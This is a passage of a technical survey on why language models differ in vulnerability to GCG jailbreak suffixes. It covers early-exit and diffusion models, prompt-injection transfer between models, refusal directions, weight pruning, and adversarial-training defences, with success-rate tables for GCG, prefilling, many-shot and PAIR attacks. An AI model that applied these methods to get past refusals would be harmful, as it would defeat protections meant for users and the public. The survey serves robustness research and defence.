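Some systems save computation by letting a model answer before its last layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, used this design to vary depth without changing the original weights. They attached small trained modules to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B after layers 15, 18 and 21. Each module predicts the next token from that layer's vectors. They then ran GCG against each of these early exits and the full 32-layer model, for 150 steps on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

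| Exit after layer | Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | Llama-3-8B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 2% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% |
| 21 | 12% | 12% |
| 32 (full model) | 28% | 28% |

On Llama 2, depth mattered much less. The success rate rose from 36% at layer 15 to 44% at full depth on HarmBench, and from 46% to 54% on AdvBench.

All four versions of Llama 3 share one embedding table, so the positions of the tokens can't explain a rise from 2% to 28%. The difference must come from how the models process the vectors afterwards.

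The early exits' resistance to attack may have little to do with safety. When stopped at layer 15, Llama 3 scored 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 62% for the full model. A model that weak may fail to write a harmful answer even when the attack gets past its refusal. At layer 18 its MMLU score was 61%, but it scored only 58% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 79% for the full model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi argue that the attack suffixes hardly reduce these scores. This shows that the suffixes do little general damage, but the early exits were already less capable without them.

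GCG's final loss was also about three times as high at layer 15 as at full depth. The exit modules were trained on textbook-like text rather than chat, so a standard affirmative opening may have been less likely at that layer even before the attack. Comparing how far the loss fell at each exit would help distinguish a higher starting loss from real resistance to the search.

### Models that don't write from left to right

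A diffusion language model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills in several positions at a time over repeated passes, so each new token can depend on text on both sides. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, adapted GCG to LLaDA, an open model of this kind, and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests that the model had not answered. Adding suffixes to the requests largely failed, but making small edits to their wording worked substantially better.

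GCG is harder to run on LLaDA's architecture than on a left-to-right model, which gives the exact probability of a target string in one pass. For LLaDA, the attacker has to estimate the loss by hiding random parts of the text and checking how well the model restores them. The recommended number of samples is 128, and each requires another pass through the model.

The resulting loss fluctuated from step to step and predicted success poorly. Among ten edited versions of one request, the only successful one had the third-worst loss. These fluctuations resemble the stochastic gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image defences, where averaging over more samples fixed the problem. But Neyroud and Corley saw no increase in volatility when they used fewer samples, so sampling noise is probably not the whole problem. The loss may measure the wrong thing for this kind of model.

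The failure of the suffixes is only weak evidence of LLaDA's robustness. The suffix search that started from random tokens checked at most 1,920 candidates per request (60 steps of 32), less than 1% of the number in a default GCG run, and no left-to-right model was tested with the same budget for comparison. The edits also had an advantage, because the attack tested the model's output for every candidate edit rather than only those with a low loss.

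State-space models replace attention with a running summary that they update at each token. In compression tests by Kuratov and colleagues, a single input vector made one such model, Mamba-1.4B, reproduce 512 tokens of a book, the same number as for Llama-3.2-1B. One vector can therefore strongly control a model without attention, although the tests did not involve refusals.

### Do attacks carry over between architectures?

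If a suffix found on one model also works on another, the two probably share some weakness. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether prompt injections transfer between models in this way. The attacker plants an instruction in something that a tool-using model will read on a user's behalf, such as an email. They used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it on Qwen3-4B, then ran the finished injections unchanged on seven other models.

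| Model | Injection fitted to one task | Injection fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The source rates are high partly because the test used only task pairs for which some injection had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

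The two 235B models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, while Qwen3-32B uses all its weights for every token. Injections fitted to one task worked about equally often on Qwen3-32B and the first 235B model, so the change of architecture did little to disrupt them. These were transfer tests, so they don't show whether a mixture of experts is harder to attack directly with GCG.

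Architecture, tokenizer and training data all change at once between model families, so the steep drop outside the Qwen family does not show that each architecture has its own weaknesses. The tokenizer alone could spoil an attack, because another model may split the same characters into different tokens and so never receive the sequence that GCG optimised. Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and a developer, and probably much of their training data.

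Some targets are also harder to attack in general. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP, an attack in which one language model writes and refines readable injections for another, directly against GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5 and about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B. A transfer rate below 2% on GPT-5 therefore reflects GPT-5's general resistance as well as its differences from Qwen.

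The optimised tokens may not have caused all the transfer within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction worked without them in about 25% of tasks in one group and 20% in another, though almost never in the other two groups. Larger Qwen models may also have followed the plain instructions.

Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones on Qwen3-4B. In two groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. Geisler and colleagues had found that gradients helped on Llama 3. If the two findings don't differ because of the tasks, gradients may be a worse guide to good tokens on Qwen3-4B than on Llama 3. That would fit the suspicion that Qwen3-4B's loss is strongly curved.

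Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Differences in architecture, tokenizer and training data can't explain this alone, because they are the same in both directions. The paper describes Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two. Perhaps that makes it more resistant, and a suffix strong enough to break it is more than strong enough to break Qwen.

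Isolating the effect of training requires keeping the architecture and tokenizer fixed. *Snare* (2026) comes close, with a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to an existing model to mislead suffix searches. This change in training was enough to make suffixes that worked well on the original model almost never work on the adapted one, without changing the width, tokenizer or basic architecture. The reverse test is less informative, because suffixes found on the adapted model failed even on that model. *Snare* trained the extra weights specifically to defend against these attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning might disrupt transfer less.

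## How do safety training and adversarial training change vulnerability?

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat share a base model, so their large difference in vulnerability to GCG probably arose in later training. How that training builds refusal may be the main reason models differ in vulnerability, with the embedding table mattering little.

### How a model represents refusal

Each layer of a model produces a vector $h$ at each position. If $r$ is a vector of length 1, the product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ points in the direction of $r$, and replacing $h$ with

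$$h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

erases that component and leaves the rest alone. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, for example, the result is $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind mediates refusal in language models. If so, an attacker doesn't have to change much inside the model. Any input that makes this one component small enough should stop the refusal, and models could differ in how far the input vectors have to move to achieve that.

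*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two groups found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it in different directions. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

Another proposal, from Qi and colleagues in 2024, is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Prefilling attacks support this. The attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, which typically gets past the refusal. Raina and colleagues, cited in *MIXAT*, found that a model's robustness correlates strongly with the first few tokens it generates. GCG exploits the same weakness by changing the prompt, usually to make the model write a compliant opening itself. Models may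 differ in how far their safety training reaches beyond that opening. Thompson and Sklar found that Llama 2 often writes the opening and then refuses anyway, which suggests that its safety training affects more of the answer than Vicuna's does.

A strong suffix might also work by drawing attention away from the request. If the positions where the answer begins attend mostly to the suffix, they receive little information about the request, and the model is less likely to refuse.

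None of these ideas has yet produced a ranking of models that researchers could check against GCG's success rates. Orgad and colleagues compared several model families, but on how cleanly each model separates the weights that produce harmful answers from those needed for everything else.

### Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues looked for these weights in three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They proceeded in four steps:

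1. They disabled refusal in a copy of the model and collected its answers to harmful requests from AdvBench.
2. They scored every weight $W$ in the attention and feed-forward layers by $W \cdot \partial L / \partial W$, where $L$ is the negative log-probability of those answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. A weight of 0.2 with a derivative of −3 has a score of −0.6, so removing it makes the harmful answers 0.6 nats less likely.
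3. They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and exempted the most important ones.
4. They set the remaining weights with the most negative scores to zero.

Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion parameters, hardly changed most benchmark scores. However, the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect on harmful answers.

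Orgad and colleagues tested GCG by optimising one suffix for 25 harmful requests together and trying it on other requests. A classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and specific). On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.281 before pruning and 0.002 after.

Pruning did not change the embedding table, so the distances between token vectors stayed the same. Changing the later layers was therefore enough to remove nearly all of the model's measured vulnerability to this attack.

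However, the result doesn't show that the search became harder. The pruned model returns to refusing even when an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for it. When Orgad and colleagues also remove its ability to refuse, it often produces gibberish. Pruning therefore makes a harmful answer less likely after a compliant opening, but GCG's loss covers only the opening, so a suffix could make the pruned model produce that opening and still get a harmfulness score near zero.

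Their description also doesn't make clear whether they optimised a new suffix for the pruned model. The score on the 25 requests used to optimise the suffix fell as well, from 0.286 to 0.002. If they optimised a new suffix, GCG failed even on the requests it was optimising for, but if they reused the old one, the drop shows only that a suffix fitted to one model fails on a slightly different one.

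Other attacks worked better on the pruned Llama. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. With 256 exchanges, pruning reduced the harmfulness score only from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 exchanges the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored most of the lost ability. The pruned models retained the knowledge and could still identify harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

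Safety training seems to create the separation that makes this pruning possible. In every model family that Orgad and colleagues tested, they could remove harmful answers with less damage to other abilities in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. They also followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the separation depended mostly on refusal and collapsed when they disabled it. The separation persisted without refusal only from the next stage onwards, which trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation once they disabled refusal.

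This is one way two models with the same architecture could come to differ internally. Orgad and colleagues measured separation by removing weights and did not compare it with GCG's success across models, so their results don't show that better separation makes a model harder to attack with GCG.

A single GCG result can be misleading, as the two Qwen models show. Before any pruning, the suffixes optimised for them scored only 0.049 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.026 on Qwen2.5-32B. The models complied, but wrote about unrelated topics such as comic-book characters and fitness tips. Zou and colleagues worried about this failure when they decided against one-word targets. It is also consistent with the suffix capturing so much attention that the request was lost.

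*MIXAT* reports that GCG succeeds on 70% of requests for each of the Qwen models, so the low scores don't mean that these models resist GCG. *MIXAT* used different requests and a different judge, but a gap this large suggests that the shared suffix caused the low scores.

### Adversarial training as a contest

Standard safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests as people write them, while adversarial training teaches it to refuse the altered versions most likely to make it comply. In continuous adversarial training, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* introduced in 2024, these versions are bounded perturbations of the request's embeddings.

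Let $x$ be a harmful request with embeddings $e(x)$, $y$ a harmful answer to it and $\tilde{y}$ a refusal. The attacker's part of the problem is to find the worst perturbation within a radius $\varepsilon$ of each token's vector:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \log p_\theta(y \mid e(x) + \delta)$$

The developer's part is to choose weights $\theta$ that do well even there:

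$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid e(x) + \delta^{*})}{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid e(x) + \delta^{*})}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term falls when the harmful answer becomes less likely and the refusal more likely. The second term keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This is a min-max problem because the developer minimises a loss that the attacker has already maximised.

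Each round of adversarial training holds the weights fixed while a few steps of projected gradient descent find a perturbation $\delta^{*}$, then holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and updates the weights once. Suppose that $\delta^{*}$ raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.40 and the update brings it down to 0.05. The next search may find a different perturbation that still raises it to 0.30, so the developer has to repeat the process until new perturbations raise it only slightly.

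The first term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely, so a model could keep improving on it by making harmful answers ever less likely, at the expense of everything else. The 2024 method therefore nearly switches off each part of the loss once that part passes a threshold. The thresholds affect how useful the model remains. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured usefulness as the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's, corrected for length. Vicuna's score fell from 76.9% to 23.6% with the original thresholds and to 36.7% with looser ones, though for Llama-3.1-8B the original thresholds did less damage.

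### What continuous training achieves and costs

Fu and Wang gave six chat models the same continuous adversarial training, with the looser thresholds and a radius of 0.05. They then attacked the models with 100 harmful requests and sampled five answers to each attack prompt. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers before and after training, followed by the usefulness score.

| Model | GCG | BEAST | PAIR | Usefulness |
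|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |

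Sixty training updates took GCG's success rate on Vicuna from about twice its rate on Llama 2 to about half. A model's vulnerability relative to other models therefore depends on more than its architecture and starting embeddings.

But Vicuna also lost far more of its usefulness. A model that answers ordinary requests badly may also write harmful answers too poor for the judge to count as successful attacks. Mistral is the extreme case, with the second-lowest GCG rate after training and by far the lowest usefulness.

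BEAST builds its suffix without gradients, so its results show whether the training merely made the gradients useless to GCG (gradient masking). If the training had only done that, BEAST should have worked about as well as before. On five of the six models, its success rate fell by more than two thirds, so gradient masking can't be the main explanation there. Some masking is possible on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell by 17 points and BEAST's by only one, although BEAST's was already low before the training.

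The rates in the table are averages over five answers. When Fu and Wang counted a prompt as successful if any of the five answers was harmful, GCG still succeeded on 31% of requests against the trained Vicuna. Their version of GCG checked about an eighth as many candidates as a default run, so a longer search might find more successful prompts.

### Perturbing hidden layers and paraphrases

Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states, the vectors that the model's layers compute, instead of the input vectors. If $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, the attacker chooses $\delta$ to make the later layers produce a harmful answer from $h_l + \delta$, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. This perturbation may not correspond to any change in the input, so the training can cover internal states that small changes to the embeddings would not produce.

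MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, changes the starting point instead. For about half of the training batches, another language model first rewrites the harmful request in a persuasive style, using one of 40 strategies. The attack then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions, these batches use inputs of the form

$$e(x') + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

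The other batches perturb the plain request, as in continuous training. A paraphrase can move the input much farther than a small perturbation radius allows, and the perturbation then covers the region around the paraphrase.

The table compares these methods on Zephyr-7B (a chat model derived from Mistral-7B) and Llama-3-8B, with the Zephyr result first in each pair. The attack columns show success rates on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The "Any attack" column counts a request if at least one of seven attacks, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

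| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85 / 47.5 | 97.5 / 67.5 | 100 / 90 | 98.8 / 98.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 55 / 52.5 | 15 / 22.5 | 77.5 / 70 | 94.0 / 84.4 |
| Continuous | 12.5 / 7.5 | 55 / 70 | 67.5 / 82.5 | 50.0 / 48.4 |
| Latent | 45 / 17.5 | 85 / 37.5 | 97.5 / 67.5 | 93.2 / 84.4 |
| MixAT | 12.5 / 22.5 | 0 / 2.5 | 15 / 25 | 74.0 / 40.0 |
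| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5 / 2.5 | 5 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 15 | 56.4 / 47.6 |

Training on paraphrases protected Llama 3 well against PAIR, which rewrites the request, but not against GCG. Continuous training protected it well against GCG but not against PAIR. The GCG results were similar on the larger Qwen models. GCG succeeded on 70% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B without adversarial training, 67.5% after training on paraphrases and 5% after continuous training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 70%, 80% and 12.5%. Perturbing the vectors, as continuous training does, therefore seems to be what protects against GCG, even though GCG uses only real tokens. The PAIR results are less consistent, because continuous training protected Qwen2.5-32B better than training on paraphrases did. PAIR succeeded on 97.5% of requests for that model without adversarial training, 92.5% after training on paraphrases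 and 65% after continuous training.

The results on Llama 3 probably differ between GCG and PAIR because GCG keeps the request's words and adds a suffix, while PAIR can replace every word. A model that has learned to refuse anything close to the original vectors may still refuse the request when a suffix follows it, but less of the original remains when the attacker rewrites the whole prompt.

MixAT closes most of the gap for paraphrases but leaves some of it for token searches. On Llama 3, GCG, a token search, succeeded on six more of the 40 requests after MixAT than after continuous training alone. That difference is small, and the continuous training ran for 760 steps while MixAT ran for 300, so the paraphrases in MixAT's training may not be the cause.

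Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training data reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both models. For Zephyr, the estimated training cost rose from about $11 to $80. R2D2, an older method that trains on GCG suffixes throughout, costs an estimated $192 for the same model. After R2D2 training, GCG failed on all 40 requests, but persuasive paraphrases still succeeded on 65%. Howe and colleagues' classifiers were similarly vulnerable when the attack moved to the beginning of the text.

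Adversarial training also works better when the training attacks are updated as the model changes. When MixAT generated them all in advance on the original Llama 3, at least one attack against the trained model succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when it generated new ones during training.

Much of the lost usefulness comes from refusing harmless requests. After MixAT, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly from 60.8% to 59.1%, but the model answered only 40% of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious. A model can lower every attack's success rate by refusing more often, so a fair comparison would hold this tendency constant. The MixAT paper varied it by scaling the small set of weights that the training had added to Zephyr. At larger scales, attacks succeeded less often and the model was less useful, but attack success fell faster with MixAT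 than with continuous training, and usefulness was similar or better at every scale. MixAT's advantage on Zephyr therefore doesn't come only from extra refusals.

The results for latent training are the hardest to interpret. The models in the table were trained for the MixAT paper. On a Llama 3 model released by the method's developers, GCG never succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded on only 40% of requests. MixAT reports that the published code did not reproduce this result. On Zephyr, another version of the method reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

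Latent training may also change how the model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares latent training with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adversarial training on embeddings. Latent training appeared to spread refusal more widely inside the model, so an attacker might have to suppress more than one direction. However, the training doesn't reliably protect a model, since at least one attack succeeded on the retrained Zephyr model for 39 of the 40 requests.

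Because all these attacks produce text, their success rates don't show how much farther an attacker would have to move the vectors to break an adversarially trained model, or whether an unconstrained embedding-space attack would still succeed every time.

### Why training on vectors might protect against tokens

The success of continuous training is puzzling because its perturbations are so small. In R1-Llama, the main model in the deadlock experiment, a typical token vector has a length of about 1.3. A perturbation radius of 0.05 is about 4% of that length, so the region around a token will rarely contain another token. GCG's suffixes lie far outside the regions this training covers.

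Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on a much simpler task, learning a linear rule from examples in a prompt. The prompt contains $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ for an unknown vector $w$, followed by a new point whose label the model must predict. Each prompt has its own $w$, so the model can't memorise the answer.

The model multiplies each point $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$, then applies one attention layer without the softmax. Fu and Wang argue that this multiplication resembles a language model's embedding lookup.

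The attack used in training differs from the one used in testing, as it does for chat models. In training, the attacker adds a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ to each embedded point $W x_i$. In testing, the attacker changes the last $M$ points, which act as a suffix, by up to $\rho$ each before they are embedded.

The exact training problem has no convenient solution, so Fu and Wang replaced its loss with an upper bound that they could minimise by formula. For a model trained this way from a standard starting point, they proved that the average error under the worst test attack is at most of the order of

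$$\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2 / N^2\right) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound grows with the length of the suffix and shrinks as the training radius grows. Training on perturbed vectors thus gives a better guarantee against changes to the input, the link Fu and Wang wanted to explain.

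How much the radius helps depends on its size relative to the singular values. If they are all 1 and we ignore the constants that the formula leaves out, a radius of 1 halves the first term, but a radius of 0.05 reduces it by less than a thousandth of a percent. Multiplying both $W$ and $\varepsilon$ by ten changes nothing, so a radius means little by itself, as in a bounded attack.

The bound also never guarantees that a trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. A model that always predicts zero can't be misled by any attack, and its error is half of the constant at the end of the bound. If the embedding matrix stays the same, a larger radius pushes the trained model's predictions towards zero, much like a chat model that refuses everything. Vicuna behaved somewhat like this in Fu and Wang's experiments, where its usefulness fell rapidly as they increased the radius.

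Fu and Wang also draw a conclusion about the embedding table. Very large singular values increase the top of the fraction, and a very small one reduces the bottom, so a robust model should have singular values that are neither. They tested this on the six chat models by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value of the embedding table. The penalty reduces the spread of the values.

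The results were mixed. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with ordinary continuous training to 15.6%, with almost no change in usefulness. On Vicuna, it rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but usefulness recovered from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, while GCG's success rate changed little.

These differences may come from a change in the loss weighting rather than from the singular values. When Fu and Wang added the penalty, they also reduced $\alpha$, the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, from 0.5 to 0.1. A smaller weight on refusing could by itself make Vicuna more useful and slightly easier to attack. They also varied the penalty's strength fivefold and were surprised that it made little difference, which they attribute to their optimiser. A run with the smaller $\alpha$ and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes.

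Vicuna and Llama 2 probably still have nearly identical embedding tables, so the spread of singular values can't explain the original gap between them, even if the penalty works.

### Perturbations that leave the data behind

Another account concerns where the perturbed vectors lie. The vectors that real text produces in a layer stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. This surface is called the data manifold, and its number of dimensions is its intrinsic dimension. An adversarial input may lie on the manifold, among vectors like those of real text, or off it, where the model had no training data.

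In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) propose that training on off-manifold inputs makes a model more robust, and that training on on-manifold inputs improves its accuracy on ordinary data. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), describes how they measured this.

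To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer, they computed for each vector the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the manifold has $I$ dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds $m$ is

$$P(\text{ratio} > m) = m^{-I}$$

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20, because the nearest neighbours in 20 dimensions are almost equally far away. We can therefore estimate $I$ from the observed ratios.

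To decide whether a perturbed vector $h$ is off the manifold, they approximated the manifold by the $k$ directions in which ordinary data vary most. If these directions are the columns of $U_k$, the vector counts as off-manifold when the part of it outside them is longer than a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\left\|h - U_k U_k^{\top} h\right\|_2 > \gamma$$

Perturbations are more likely to leave the data manifold when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. If the data vary in only 20 of 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation has about 7% of its length within those 20, and nearly all of it leads off the manifold. If the data vary in 200 of 768 dimensions, about half of its length lies within those 200. An attack's perturbations aren't random, but Altinisik and colleagues found that the distances they measured largely followed the same pattern.

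In BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and usually serve as classifiers, the intrinsic dimension relative to the layer's width starts high and falls with depth. In image models and in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, it starts low and rises with depth. Perturbing the embeddings therefore produces mostly on-manifold inputs in BERT and mostly off-manifold inputs in Llama 2. By this account, the same training should improve BERT's accuracy without adding much robustness, and should make Llama 2 more robust but somewhat less accurate.

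To test this directly, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT to classify reviews and applied the perturbations at eight depths, from the input to the last layer. The later the layer, the better the classifier withstood the word-swapping attack TextFooler, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed about the same. The account predicts this result, but other things also change with depth, such as the typical length of the vectors and the amount of network left to distort a perturbation.

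The training method SMAAT perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, which in BERT is the last. On Yelp reviews, it raised BERT's average accuracy under three word-swapping attacks from 8.0% to 75.9%, while accuracy without an attack stayed at 97.0%. All the layers below the perturbation were frozen, including the embedding table and the attention layers, so the whole gain came from retraining the classifier on top of them.

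They also trained safety filters, small classifiers that screen prompts for a chat model, and attacked them with GCG suffixes. On one set of harmful prompts, a standard BERT filter caught none of the attacks and one trained with SMAAT caught all of them. On a harder set, the depth of the perturbation mattered much less for BERT than for RoBERTa. The BERT filter caught 51.6% of attacks when trained with SMAAT and 48.5% when trained on perturbed embeddings. For RoBERTa, the rates were 96.8% and 34.0%.

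For models such as Llama 2, the lowest intrinsic dimension is in the first layer, so SMAAT would be the same as ordinary training on perturbed embeddings. This is consistent with the strong protection that continuous training gives against GCG. Latent training fits the account less well. It perturbs deeper layers, which should help less, but on the Llama 3 models in the MixAT paper it protected less than continuous training against GCG and more against PAIR.

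The account also doesn't explain the differences between chat models. Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral all have low intrinsic dimension in their early layers, but the same continuous training reduced GCG's success rate by 85% on Vicuna, 90% on Mistral and only 42% on Llama 2.

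## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

None of the explanations so far predicts how unevenly adversarial training protects different models. Existing chat models differ in many ways at once, so comparing more of them won't show which explanation is right. A useful experiment has to create conditions where the explanations predict different results. The table shows how each explanation predicts a resistant model will differ from a vulnerable one.

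| The resistant model has | Bounded vector attack | Unconstrained vector attack | Token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small slope | Needs a larger radius | Succeeds, but moves the vectors farther | Fails more often, because each swap changes the loss less |
| Misleading curvature | Needs more and smaller steps | Succeeds | Fails more often, and ranking tokens by gradient helps little |
| Awkward token geometry | No difference | No difference | Needs more loss checks |
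| Narrower vectors | Perhaps slightly harder | Dictates only shorter outputs | No difference |
| Stronger refusal structure | Harder for harmful requests only | Succeeds, but needs more steps for harmful requests | Harder for harmful requests only |
| A badly fitted attack | Gap shrinks after retuning | Gap shrinks after retuning | Gap shrinks after retuning |

Unconstrained attacks usually succeed eventually, so they separate the explanations only if the researcher records the number of steps and the distance moved. Bounded attacks and token searches are most informative together. A model that is vulnerable to bounded attacks but resists token search probably has misleading curvature or awkward token geometry. If it resists both, a small slope or strong refusal is more likely. Testing a harmless target can then help distinguish these two, because a generally small slope should slow every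 attack, while refusal should slow only attacks with harmful targets.

The five experiments below are proposals, although researchers have already run parts of the checkpoint test and the candidate test.

### Rescaling the embedding table

A measure of smoothness can't explain GCG's results if it changes while they stay the same. As shown earlier, multiplying the embedding table by $c$ and dividing by $c$ at the input can change such a measure without changing the results. The experiment needs one model and no training, and it varies only $c$, keeping the prompts, the target and the search's random seeds the same. Powers of two such as ¼, 4 and 16 are convenient because they add no rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the model also uses the embedding table for its output, the output layer needs an unscaled copy.

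The experiment records each measurement, and the suffix that GCG finds, before and after the change. GCG should choose exactly the same tokens both times. If it doesn't, something in the attack code depends on scale, such as the distance penalty in Faster-GCG. Raw slope, raw curvature and success at a fixed radius will all change, so none of them can explain token attacks. For example, if model A's slope is half that of model B, setting $c = ¼$ makes it twice that of model B, but GCG does no better on model A than before. The smaller slope therefore can't be why model A resists GCG.

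In a harsher version, the researcher multiplies the embedding table by an invertible matrix and undoes the multiplication at the input. This changes which tokens are nearest neighbours, so even the product of slope and spacing may change. Measurements on real token swaps stay the same. For a random sample of single-token swaps, let $\hat\Delta$ be the change in loss that the gradient predicts and $\Delta$ the true change. The typical size of $\Delta$ shows how far one swap can move the loss, and the rank correlation between $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ shows how well the gradient guides the search. For token attacks, these two measures can replace slope and curvature, and they don't require a unit of distance.

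### Training matched models that differ in one feature

To isolate a feature, researchers could train small models on the same text in the same order and change one thing at a time.

| Feature | Change | Result that would count against an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates | Width changes GCG's success as much as it changes the output that free vectors can dictate |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 or 128,000 tokens | Tokens lie closer together, but GCG needs as many loss checks |
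| Output embeddings | Same table as the input, or a separate one | Token spacing changes, but GCG's success doesn't |
| Normalisation | With or without layers that rescale vectors | Slope (corrected for spacing) changes, but bounded attacks need the same radius |
| Adversarial training | Radius of 0, ½ or 1 token spacing | Bounded attacks fail within the radius, but GCG succeeds as before |

The width result would count against Fort's law, and the normalisation result would count against the slope explanation. The results for vocabulary and output embeddings would count against the token-geometry explanation. If adversarial training stops only the bounded attacks, protecting the region around each token is not enough to stop a token search.

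Some features are hard to change alone. A wider model has more parameters, so researchers need a second wide model with fewer layers to match the total. A larger vocabulary changes how text splits into tokens and lets a 20-token suffix hold more information, about 339 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens compared with 299 bits with 32,000. To avoid training new models, researchers can restrict GCG to a random half or quarter of one model's vocabulary, which spaces the candidates farther apart without changing the model.

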